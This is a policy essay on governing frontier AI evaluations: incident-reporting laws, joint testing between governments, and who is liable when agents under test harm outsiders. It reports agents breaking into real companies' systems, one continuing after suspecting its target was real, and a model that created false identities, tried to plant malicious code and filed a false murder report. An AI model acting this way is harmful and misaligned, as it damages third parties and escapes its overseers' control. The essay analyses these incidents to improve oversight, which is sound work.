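Legislators have been most specific about incident reports. California acted first, with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York later brought its own law closer to SB 53, but the two laws still set different deadlines for reporting incidents.

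| Law | Normal deadline | If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Who must report | Does it cover a test before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovering the incident | 24 hours | Developer | Yes, but only for a narrow set of incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | 24 hours | Developer | Yes, but only for a narrow set of incidents |
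| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining, or learning enough to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred | 24 hours | Developer | Yes, but only for a narrow set of incidents |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | No separate deadline | Developer | Unclear |

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Carahsoft, a software reseller, gives the same date for the Illinois reporting duty.

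None of the four laws requires the tester to report incidents, so a contractor who sees an agent escape and delays reporting it breaks none of these reporting rules. If a contractor or government institute tells the developer about the escape, the developer's time limit for reporting begins in New York and Illinois. Those states will also let members of the public report incidents, but officials must review a developer's report and only "may" review one from the public.

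The state laws can cover unreleased models because they define a frontier model by the computing power used in training. But their definition of a "critical safety incident", which is essentially the same in all three states, limits them. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model counts only if someone dies or gets hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to bring it out.

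The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how much this leaves out. It caused no reported deaths or injuries, so it would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI. The test was meant to bring out hacking, not deception, so the exemption might not apply. But OpenAI could dispute whether the agents had deceived it and whether the risk of catastrophe had risen. An agent that broke into a hospital's network and read patients' files might also trigger no duty to report under these laws.

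Illinois and New York also define catastrophic risk to exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government." If the NSA ran a test on its own range and caused serious harm, a developer might argue that it had no duty to report that harm.

The European definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious harm to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. But the AI Act generally does not apply to testing before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Developers of the most advanced models, however, have to notify the Commission while they are still building them, which suggests that some duties begin before release. It is unclear which rule would apply to an agent that escaped from a closed test onto the internet.

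### Objections to a statute

Legislation is slow enough that a developer can release several models before a new rule takes effect. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the act, since amended, takes effect about 18 months after passage. Illinois will not require audits until 2028. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

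The speed at which AI models change is a good reason to keep technical details out of statutes. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, for example, could soon cover many harmless models and miss a smaller but dangerous one. But that speed is a weaker argument against fixing the roles by law, because the question of who may stop a run does not change with each new model. Legislators can also leave details to officials, as the EU did with the access rules the Commission wrote in July 2026.

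A more serious worry is that developers would stop cooperating and start preparing a legal defence. OpenAI's lawyers, for example, might have objected to giving METR and Redwood Research its agents' transcripts if a regulator could have used them to justify a fine. The European rules partly support this worry. The Commission normally has five years to fine a developer for a violation, and a request for access to a model during an investigation restarts that period. A developer therefore has reason to treat an evaluation as the possible start of a case against it.

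Supporters of legislation can reply that voluntary testing has the same problem, since American regulators may use CAISI's evaluations too. A statute can at least limit how officials use what they learn. For example, Illinois and New York exempt incident reports from freedom-of-information requests. A legislature could go further and bar regulators from fining a developer over an incident it reported promptly, while keeping the penalty for hiding one. Developers would still be cautious, but they would have a reason to report early.

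Laws also have limited reach over other governments' testers. Illinois cannot order UK AISI to report an escaped agent, and a state generally cannot regulate a federal agency such as the NSA. The European Commission can fine Anthropic but not CAISI.

The best reply is that a law could regulate testers through the developer, which usually has customers in many countries. It could forbid the developer to hand over an unreleased model until the tester has agreed in writing to report any escape within an hour and to obey an order to stop. This would probably work for contractors and nonprofits, since they need the developer's permission to test anything. It would work less well for government testers, because a developer may not feel able to refuse its own government and would have little hope of enforcing the agreement against a foreign one. Governments would therefore have to make these promises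 to each other.

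## The case for sharing tests between governments

In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to test AI models together. Supporters of this kind of cooperation point out that models are rarely used only in the country that tested them. A developer in California can release a model to users in London, Nairobi and Tokyo on the same day, and a criminal in any of those cities can use it against victims in another. DSIT, Britain's science and technology ministry, argued in December 2025 that AI systems spread globally, "so our approach to evaluating them has to be global too".

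Few governments have enough specialists to do all the testing themselves, and even the European Commission's AI Office may be short of them. Some skills are also hard to hire for at home. An American team can count how often a model seems to refuse a request in Kiswahili, but it needs a fluent speaker to judge whether each answer was a refusal.

Governments may also doubt each other's results. CAISI (2026), for example, wrote that it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in international discussions about evaluation. This is normal for a government office, but a foreign minister who hears that an American model did well in CAISI's tests may reasonably want her own staff to have taken part.

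### What the two governments agreed

The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the memorandum of understanding that the UK and US agreed on 1 April 2024. Their institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, explore staff exchanges, and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They would share information about all their activities, but only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

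That condition could exclude a lot of information. Secrecy laws are national laws, so the Americans did not promise to pass on classified findings. A developer's contract with one institute could also stop that institute from telling the other anything about an unreleased model. The summary does not include rules on who leads a joint test, who may stop it or who reports an incident, although the memorandum itself might.

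### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Within months, the institutes had gone beyond public models. In autumn 2024, they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* called their tests "separate but complementary". MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) described the work as parallel testing, which is more accurate than "joint".

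| Subject | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Public multiple-choice questions on practical research, with and without specialist software | Did not publish its findings |
| Cyber-attacks | 40 public hacking challenges | 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private |
| Software and AI development | Public tasks in improving a machine-learning model | Private tasks in software engineering and general reasoning |
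| Safeguards (Sonnet only) | Public jailbreaks | Public and private jailbreaks |

According to the technical report on Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), staff tried their tests on a set of practice tasks, corrected the prompts and environments, and then ran the full set. The institutes helped each other with methods and interpretation, and gave Anthropic their initial findings before the launch. In the published reports, they credited each finding to one institute. They published the results four weeks after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's.

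The British institute withheld its biology findings both times. In the published summaries, the institutes did not give a reason or mention whether the American team had seen the findings.

For o1, experts from the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA also helped the American institute by reading records of the model's hacking attempts and commenting on how realistic the challenges were. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* mentions these experts only in connection with the American tests.

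Both models are long out of date, so their scores now matter mainly for how the two institutes' results differed. In the American hacking test, Sonnet solved 32.5% of the challenges, slightly fewer than the best older model's 35%. In the British test, it did better than the best older model on tasks for a "cybersecurity apprentice", by 36% to 29%. According to the summary, o1 did better than the best older model in the American test, by 45% to 35%, but worse in the British one, by 36% to 46%.

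These results do not contradict each other, because the institutes used different challenges and warned that small differences might be due to chance. But a government that had seen only one set of results would probably have been too confident about how the new model compared with older ones. This is good evidence for testing in more than one place.

The summary gives o1's score on the British apprentice-level tasks as 36%, but the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives it as 46%, equal to the best older model's. The institutes counted a task as solved if o1 managed it in at least one of ten attempts. Unless the summary's figure rests on a different way of counting, one of the two is a mistake. Readers know whom to ask about it because the institutes attributed the score to the British team.

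OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its safety report on o1 but left out the results. The institutes wrote that nobody should take their findings as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release". So they never had to settle whose view would prevail if one institute thought a model too dangerous to launch and the other did not.

### The network's three exercises

A larger group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began testing together in October 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

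The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a trial run on Llama-3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Their specialists met every week in October and November. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that their scores on the same set of school maths problems at first differed by more than five percentage points. The teams swapped code and output logs and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and had extracted its final answers from the text in different ways. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

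On a reading test, the American team scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The gap was not due to an error. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving their prompts, while the others gave it basic instructions. Neither approach is wrong. An ordinary user may get something like the British result, but a determined criminal will work on his prompts, so the American result may be a better guide to the danger.

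The second exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, covered ten languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) said that Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, but *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) says that Singapore did. Singapore ran the tests in every language on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The other institutes helped translate more than 6,000 prompts, and each checked the answers in one to three languages. Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese tests themselves, to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

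Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, within about 10 to 15%. The exercise also showed why testers need to be fluent. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a blunt refusal, which would be impolite. In Cantonese, Malay and several other languages, they sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. A tester who understood only the warning might have marked such an answer as safe.

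The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and France contributed 13 from an existing collection. All the tools in this part were simulated, so no real money moved when an agent tried to send stolen funds.

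For the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models with the same basic settings, and then each varied different settings, such as the number of attempts. Other members, including Canada, Kenya and South Korea, helped to analyse the transcripts. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the models ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so they may have been better at hacking than their scores suggested.

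*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes that led each of these exercises also ran the models. Kenya progressed from checking answers to designing tasks, but there is no record of its staff running a model. This weakens the argument from trust. A Kenyan official who doubts the results can check the Kiswahili translations, but she still has to trust that another institute ran the test properly. She could repeat a test on a downloadable model if Kenya's institute had enough computing power, which it may not.

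Even the United States has not always taken part. The full reports on the second and third exercises do not list it as a participant, although the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources recorded that the United States attended the network's July 2025 meeting.

In November 2026, Adan and colleagues counted only these three published exercises. Since running them, the network has concentrated on how to test. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. It completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the guide after a meeting in Seoul.

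### Secret models are harder to share

The teams that tested Llama could each download a copy, run it for as long as they liked and show its answers to anyone. An institute can test an unreleased model only for as long as the developer allows, and the model may also change before launch. The version of o1 that the institutes received lacked some planned safeguards and had trouble using software tools, so the institutes had to adapt their tests.

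Secrecy also makes it harder to explain why results differ. The three teams found out why their maths scores differed by reading each other's logs. For an unreleased model, the developer may consider those logs a trade secret, and an institute may not want to reveal its private test questions even to an ally. Two governments could then have scores that differ by five points the day before a launch and be unable to find out why.

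Supporters of joint testing suggest rehearsing on a public model such as Llama. Two institutes can find the mistakes in their methods there, then run the corrected tests separately on the secret model. They can also settle the plan in advance. The AI Security Institute already designs and approves its experiments, and drafts its report, before setting up the model. If CAISI did the same and the two exchanged plans, they would at least know about any differences in method before the results came in. But rehearsing with imitation tools on a well-known model is poor preparation for dealing with an agent that breaks out of its test network.

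### Microsoft's two agreements

When CAISI signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, at least one of them also made an agreement with Britain. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that all three agreed to give both CAISI and UK AISI their models for testing before release, but it describes only Microsoft's British agreement in any detail, so the claim about the other two is less certain.

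Microsoft and UK AISI will study how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, and how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations. Microsoft will work with the Americans on ways to provoke unexpected behaviour and on shared datasets and procedures for testing. Natasha Crampton, who leads responsible AI at Microsoft, said that testing for national security risks "necessarily must be a collaborative endeavor with governments".

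Microsoft has parallel agreements with the British and American governments. Suppose UK AISI finds that an unreleased Microsoft model can help someone sabotage a power grid. The institute's contract with Microsoft could prevent it from telling CAISI, because the 2024 memorandum makes sharing subject to contracts. A clause in each agreement allowing the two institutes to exchange findings about the same model would remove this obstacle. Microsoft would give up little, because it has already shown its model to both.

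### Findings that an ally may not see

Secrecy laws are harder to change than company contracts. The NSA might give CAISI intelligence on condition that it stays within the US government. If CAISI's test then showed that a model could do what the intelligence described, CAISI might be unable to tell the British government why the result was alarming, or even that it was alarming. Britain and the United States are close intelligence partners and can share more than most countries, so the problem would be worse in the network, whose ten members do not all have such close ties.

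One reply is that an ally needs the warning more than the evidence. CAISI could tell UK AISI that a model gives dangerous help with a certain kind of attack, without revealing how it knows that the attack matters. This would often be enough for UK AISI to run its own tests of it. But UK AISI would have to take the American judgement on trust, and lack of trust was one of the reasons for testing together.

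If American and British experts test a model separately, each using their own secret information, and both conclude that it is dangerous, their agreement is convincing even though neither side has seen the other's evidence. But if they disagree, they may not be able to tell each other why. The developer could then know more than either government, since both institutes report their results to it.

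### When two governments want different things

Governments disagree on what a model should refuse to do. In their summary of the Sonnet tests, the two institutes noted that countries, including their own, take different approaches to acceptable use. One institute could therefore tell a developer that its model is too willing to answer certain questions, while the other could say it is not. Both may also ask for another week of testing when the developer has only one week to spare.

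The institutes can reduce this problem by giving their feedback jointly, as the American institute planned to do under its 2024 agreements. A developer can follow one list of suggestions more easily than two that conflict.

Joint advice will not resolve a conflict between the laws of two jurisdictions. The European Commission can now demand a model's weights for an evaluation, and the US Commerce Department has shown it is willing to use export controls on a frontier model. If the US government barred an American developer from sending its weights abroad and the Commission ordered it to provide them, the developer would have to disobey one of them.

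The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 came close to this situation. The American directive required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national. As written, that included the British government's testers, although UK AISI had helped test the model's safeguards. Even if the US government might have made exceptions, the episode shows how much joint testing depends on it. The major American developers are under its jurisdiction, so it can probably end an ally's access before the ally can object.

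People who favour cooperation can reply that this is a reason to put more in writing. The two governments could agree that a restriction on foreign users does not apply to an ally's official testers, or that each will consult the other before restricting a model both are testing. A president could still ignore such a promise in an emergency, but officials would have to think about the ally before acting, and the ally would have clear grounds for complaint.

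### No common superior

The president can settle a disagreement between CAISI and another American agency, but nobody can settle one between CAISI and UK AISI. As the network's coordinator, Britain can organise meetings and guide the work, but the published accounts of its role include no power to overrule another member.

This did little harm in the exercises so far, because the teams were doing research. They resolved the dispute over maths scores by finding the errors. For the reading test, where there was no error to find, they could report a range of scores. A range is a sensible scientific result, but it may not help a minister who has only days to decide whether to ask a developer to delay a launch.

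Having no shared superior could do more harm while a test is running. If British staff watching an agent on American servers see it connect to a stranger's computer at three in the morning, Washington time, they cannot order anyone in the United States to stop the test.

The best reply is that governments can settle this in advance without giving anyone authority over both of them. They can keep their runs separate, as they did with Sonnet and o1, so that each institute is responsible for stopping its own. If they share a run, they can let either side stop it, since a mistaken stop usually only causes a delay. Each can also promise to report an escape to the other within an hour. These steps don't settle who should prevail in a dispute over release, but each government can still make its own decision about release.

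Even rivals can agree to exchange warnings. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Exchanging warnings requires much less trust than a joint test, because neither government has to show the other a model, a test question or a secret finding. If an agent escaped from an American test and got into a Chinese hospital's network, a quick message could help the hospital find it and keep Beijing from mistaking the intrusion for a deliberate attack. But American officials could send the message only if the people running the test told them about the escape.

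## Who is responsible when a test harms an outsider

From April 2026 onwards, AI agents under test broke into the systems of real organisations, and the people running the tests often didn't know there was anything to report. In some cases, months passed before the developer learned what its model had done.

Responsibility for such a break-in could fall on the model's developer, whoever built the test environment or whoever ran the test. The developer made the model, so it might answer for whatever the model does, wherever it runs. But an agent on a properly sealed network can't reach outsiders, which is a reason to blame whoever built the environment. Whoever ran the test decided to start it and was probably in the best position to watch it. The choice between these views matters little if one company did all three jobs, but in a joint test it could determine whether a developer, a contractor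 or a government institute is responsible.

### Four developers and one contractor

Many of the known break-ins happened in tests involving Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv that runs simulations to measure how well frontier models can carry out cyber-attacks. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded the company in 2023 and that it raised $80 million in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have each disclosed that a model broke into a real organisation's systems during a test involving Irregular.

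Anthropic has given the fullest account. It was testing its own models in environments that Irregular had built. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, as Anthropic intended, and Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the environment had an open path to the internet, and the models treated the real systems they found there as part of the exercise (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Three Claude models got into the live production systems of three organisations. The earliest break-in was in April.

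Anthropic didn't notice the break-ins for about three months. The State of AI reports that Anthropic went looking only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July. It then reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into an outside organisation, and four of the six affected the same one, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). That is about one run in 23,500, so staff reading a small random sample of the records would almost certainly have missed them. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed either. Anthropic had contacted or tried to contact all three by the time it published its findings on 30 July, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*.

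OpenAI disclosed a similar case on 4 August. Its models had internet access by mistake during a hacking exercise, and one of them broke into a real website with the same name as the invented target. A person familiar with the matter told Griffin and Metz that the test was the same Irregular evaluation that had led to Anthropic's break-ins.

Meta confirmed its own case the next day, after The Information had reported it. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside online service, and Irregular noticed and told Meta. According to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, The Information also reported that the model had altered the victim's internal environment. It is not entirely clear who was running the test. Hamit writes that Irregular was examining the model, while Griffin and Metz describe a test environment that Meta was working on with Irregular.

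Google's case was the last to become public, although it happened in May. *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (News, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, names Irregular as the company that ran the test. Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies, one of which had the same name as the invented target. Google says the model stopped each intrusion once it recognised that the systems were real. Irregular told Google about the intrusions at the end of July, and Google disclosed them publicly on 18 September, after the Journal asked about them.

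Each developer could see only its own runs, but Irregular worked with all four. It told Reuters that Meta's incident was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and later said that Google's case matched the earlier ones. If anyone had spotted the open connection in April, Irregular might have closed it before Google's test in May. A contractor that finds a fault in one client's test is therefore responsible for warning all its clients, which none of them could do in its place.

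### A test with deliberate internet access

UK AISI ran the test in which the testing environment is hardest to blame. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in 122 runs and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of the runs. The model created false identities, contacted real people and tried to add malicious code to a widely used open-source project, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. The Turkish broadcaster adds that the institute called it the most serious documented case of AI deception so far.

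UK AISI reported the incident on 4 August. Anthropic had supplied the model, which again ran without its cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this case from the break-ins in Irregular's environment, because Mythos 5 was meant to have internet access in the British test but had it by mistake in the others.

Testers may have good reason to connect an agent to the internet, because they may learn little from imitations about what a model will do to real websites and real people. But if they choose to connect it, they can't blame the result on a bad connection, and they have to watch the agent closely enough to stop it before it affects a stranger. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8% of runs, which is often enough that anyone who repeats the experiment should expect them.

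Anthropic also bears some responsibility, since it trained a model that did things its testers had not allowed. But UK AISI had the last chance to prevent the harm, and could have run the same model on a closed network. The case for holding whoever runs the test mainly responsible is therefore stronger here than in Anthropic's own tests, where the testers believed the models had no internet access.

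### Hugging Face had no contractor to blame

The attack on Hugging Face is a useful comparison because it arose in a test that OpenAI ran on its own models, without an institute or outside contractor.

OpenAI wasn't the first to notice the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably behind it, and told the public the next day.

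OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after it began, much faster than the three months Anthropic needed. The difference may have more to do with the victim than with the lack of a contractor in OpenAI's case. Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it, whereas two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case noticed nothing. A developer that relies on victims to raise the alarm may therefore miss attacks on companies with weaker security teams.

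### How long it took to warn anyone

More cases came to light in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified each agency. The company considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and wrote that their real-world impact was minimal.

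A State Department official said that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public form in August and another one in May, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department did not process any of them. A Claude model also sent Philadelphia's police a false report of a murder. These cases came from both tests and internal use, so they don't all bear on joint testing, but they show how long a warning can take to reach the people affected.

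In the table, the gap runs from the event to the first known warning to anyone outside the organisation that discovered it.

| Case | Event | Discovery | First known warning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models in Irregular's environment | April, for the earliest | Anthropic, between 21 and 30 July | Anthropic contacted or tried to contact the victims by 30 July | About three months |
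| Google's model in Irregular's test | May | Irregular, by the end of July | Irregular told Google at the end of July | Two to three months |
| OpenAI's models in Irregular's evaluation | Before 4 August | By 4 August | OpenAI told the public on 4 August, if not others earlier | Unknown |
| Meta's model in Irregular's environment | Before 5 August | Irregular, by 5 August | Irregular told Meta by 5 August | Unknown |
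| Claude Mythos 5 in UK AISI's test | July | By 4 August | UK AISI told the public on 4 August, if not others earlier | Five weeks at most |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July | Three to five days |
| Claude's visa applications | May and August | Anthropic, in late September | Anthropic told the State Department by 9 October | About four months or more, for the one in May |
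| Claude's false murder report | Early August or before | Anthropic, in late September | Anthropic told the police by 9 October | More than two months |
| Australian Medicare case | 18 June | By 10 September | The Australian government learned of it on 10 September | 84 days |

The case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is relevant here only because of the delay. Twelve weeks is a long time for a government not to know about unauthorised access in its health system, because until it knows, officials can't check what happened to patients' records or reassure patients.

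A long gap between an incident and its disclosure can mean that nobody noticed the incident, or that somebody noticed and kept quiet. TRT Haber wrote that Anthropic had concealed the false murder report for more than two months. But RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, relaying Axios, reports that Anthropic found these incidents only in late September. If so, the company was unaware of the false report for most of that period, and the failure was in its monitoring rather than its honesty.

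The two cases call for different remedies. A legal deadline of 72 hours that starts when the developer learns of an incident would not have helped the organisations that Claude broke into in April, since Anthropic took no more than nine days from starting its search to publishing the results. Those organisations needed someone to watch the runs. Google knew about its incident by the end of July and told the public seven weeks later, so a reporting rule would have made a difference there, provided that it covered break-ins without serious harm.

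Warning a victim can also be difficult. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) describes how a security researcher, Guillaume Valadon, tried to report that internal CISA keys were in a public repository. Nine notification emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem through a reporter. This happened to a cybersecurity agency, so Anthropic's statement that it had "attempted to contact" some victims is believable. But a tester that gets no reply should keep trying, for example through the national cybersecurity agency, because the victim's network may still have a vulnerability that others can use.

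### What the companies said went wrong

Anthropic and Meta gave different explanations for the same fault in the same contractor's environment. Anthropic attributed its break-ins to "a misunderstanding between our evaluation partner and us", accepting some of the blame. Meta attributed its own to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", leaving the blame with the contractor.

Irregular agreed that someone had unintentionally left internet access open, and it promised a white paper on how to contain models safely. It also stressed that the incident with Meta's model "did not involve a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". This fairly corrects any impression that the model broke out of a sealed network, but it is less reassuring about Irregular, since leaving a connection open is a more basic mistake than failing to stop a new kind of attack.

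Meta may well be right about the immediate cause, but it chose the contractor and supplied the model, and a developer can test whether a network reaches the internet before running a model on it. Anthropic's account of a "misunderstanding" is franker but omits the most useful detail, which is what was misunderstood. Irregular may have thought that Anthropic wanted the connection, or each company may have assumed that the other had closed it. In either case, someone should have explicitly decided whether to approve the environment, and no company has identified anyone who did.

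Google, by contrast, told the Journal that the break-ins did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm, and compared them to a "bug bounty" programme. Its spokesperson Heather Adkins said "the model acted appropriately". Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, disagreed and said models were "doing actual cyberattacks".

The comparison with a bug bounty is weak. In a bounty programme, a company gives strangers permission to look for flaws in its own systems and rewards them for reporting what they find. CISA and four allied agencies advise software suppliers to assure researchers publicly that anti-hacking laws permit their good-faith work. Neither A News nor Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that the three companies had given Google's model permission to enter their systems. Hindustan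 Times reports that Google notified authorities, but not which ones or when, and neither outlet mentions a warning to the companies. A company that doesn't know about a break-in can't fix the weakness or judge whether the intruder did any harm.

Developers were still deciding for themselves what to tell the public. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also reports that Google thought public disclosure unnecessary. Two days before Google's confirmation, OpenAI published a framework for reporting incidents, along with six previously undisclosed examples of misbehaving models.

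### The model and the environment both mattered

In the four Irregular cases, models from four competing companies went through what Irregular described as the same fault, so a mistake in one developer's training can't be the whole explanation. None of the break-ins would have happened the way they did if Irregular had sealed the network. This is strong evidence that Irregular, which built the environment, had a large share of the responsibility.

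According to A News, Google's model stopped after recognising a real system, but Claude Opus 4.7 continued after suspecting that it had reached a real company, and OpenAI's model mistook its target for part of the simulation. The evidence is limited to a handful of runs, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. Still, it suggests that developers can reduce the damage from a badly sealed network by training their models to stop when they reach a real system. A rule that put all the responsibility on the contractor would give developers less reason to do so.

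Hamit reports that Anthropic found no evidence that its models had pursued goals of their own or deliberately tried to escape. That is reassuring about the models' goals, but it doesn't help an organisation whose production systems they entered. The tasks called for breaking into computers, so a model that followed its instructions could still do a lot of damage if it carried them out on the wrong systems.

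It therefore makes more sense to assign responsibility by task than to choose a single culprit. The builder should be responsible for sealing the network. The developer should be responsible for checking the seal before sending a model without safeguards, and for how the model behaves if the seal fails. Whoever runs the test should be responsible for watching it and stopping it. These duties overlap, as they should, because a break-in then requires several people to fail at once. The overlap also fits Thompson's advice to describe failures narrowly. In the Irregular cases, the public knows roughly who left the connection open, but not who was supposed to check it or who, if anyone, was watching.

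### Contract, negligence and computer misuse

The contracts between Irregular and the four developers aren't public. They could resolve most of the remaining questions, such as who had to check the network, how soon Irregular had to report a fault and who pays if a victim sues. Anthropic's account of a misunderstanding suggests that its contract was unclear about internet access, or that staff didn't follow it.

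NIST had anticipated the general problem at its workshop on 14 May 2026, where more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society discussed AI incidents. In the opening slides, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) distinguished attacks on an AI system from harm that an AI system causes. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the workshop identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities. Participants also wanted clear responsibilities across vendors and their partners, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. By the day of the workshop, a Claude model had broken into at least one outside organisation, but Anthropic did not find out for another two months.

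Even a good contract would do little for the victim directly. A contract generally binds only the parties that signed it, so a company whose server an agent entered could not usually enforce Irregular's promises to Meta. An indemnity, in which one party agrees to cover the other's losses, would determine which of them finally paid, but the victim could normally still sue either company.

The victim would more likely sue for negligence, which does not require a contract. The victim would generally have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of reasonable care, failed in that duty and so caused it a loss. The argument for a duty is good, because anyone who tells an agent to break into computers can foresee that it may break into an outsider's if the network is open. It has also become easier to argue that a tester was careless. In April a company might have said that nobody expected such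 an accident, but it could hardly say so after Anthropic's disclosure in July.

Proving a loss that the law recognises may be harder. If an agent reads some files and leaves, the victim's main loss is often the staff time spent checking and repairing systems. American and British courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by carelessness. But negligence law has an advantage for joint tests, because a court can find several parties at fault, such as the developer and the contractor, and divide the damages between them.

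Computer-misuse law fits these accidents less well. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 mainly cover people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Staff who believed they were attacking an imitation company did not intend to enter a real one. The American act lets some victims sue, but not for negligent software design.

The legal position might change if someone realised that the target was real and let the agent continue. Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly continued after suspecting that its target was real, but a model is not a legal person, and it is unsettled whether a court would treat its suspicion as its developer's knowledge. A human who read that suspicion on a screen and did nothing would be in a much worse position. So would a tester who saw an agent take an unauthorised action on the live internet and then started the next run without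 changing anything.

Public officials may bring cases too. The Straits Times reported that a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve all documents that might be relevant to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that it would take the request seriously. Such requests matter because the developer and its contractors hold almost all the evidence. A victim may have a record of the intrusion, but it can't see the agent's task and instructions or the emails about who was meant to close the connection.

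### What the ten practices assign

On 16 October 2026, CAISSI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training or testing of AI agents. (The administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) The practices draw partly on CAISSI's experience of running secure tests, according to ExecutiveGov. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as saying that they apply particularly to unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", which describes the models in the Irregular and UK AISI tests well.

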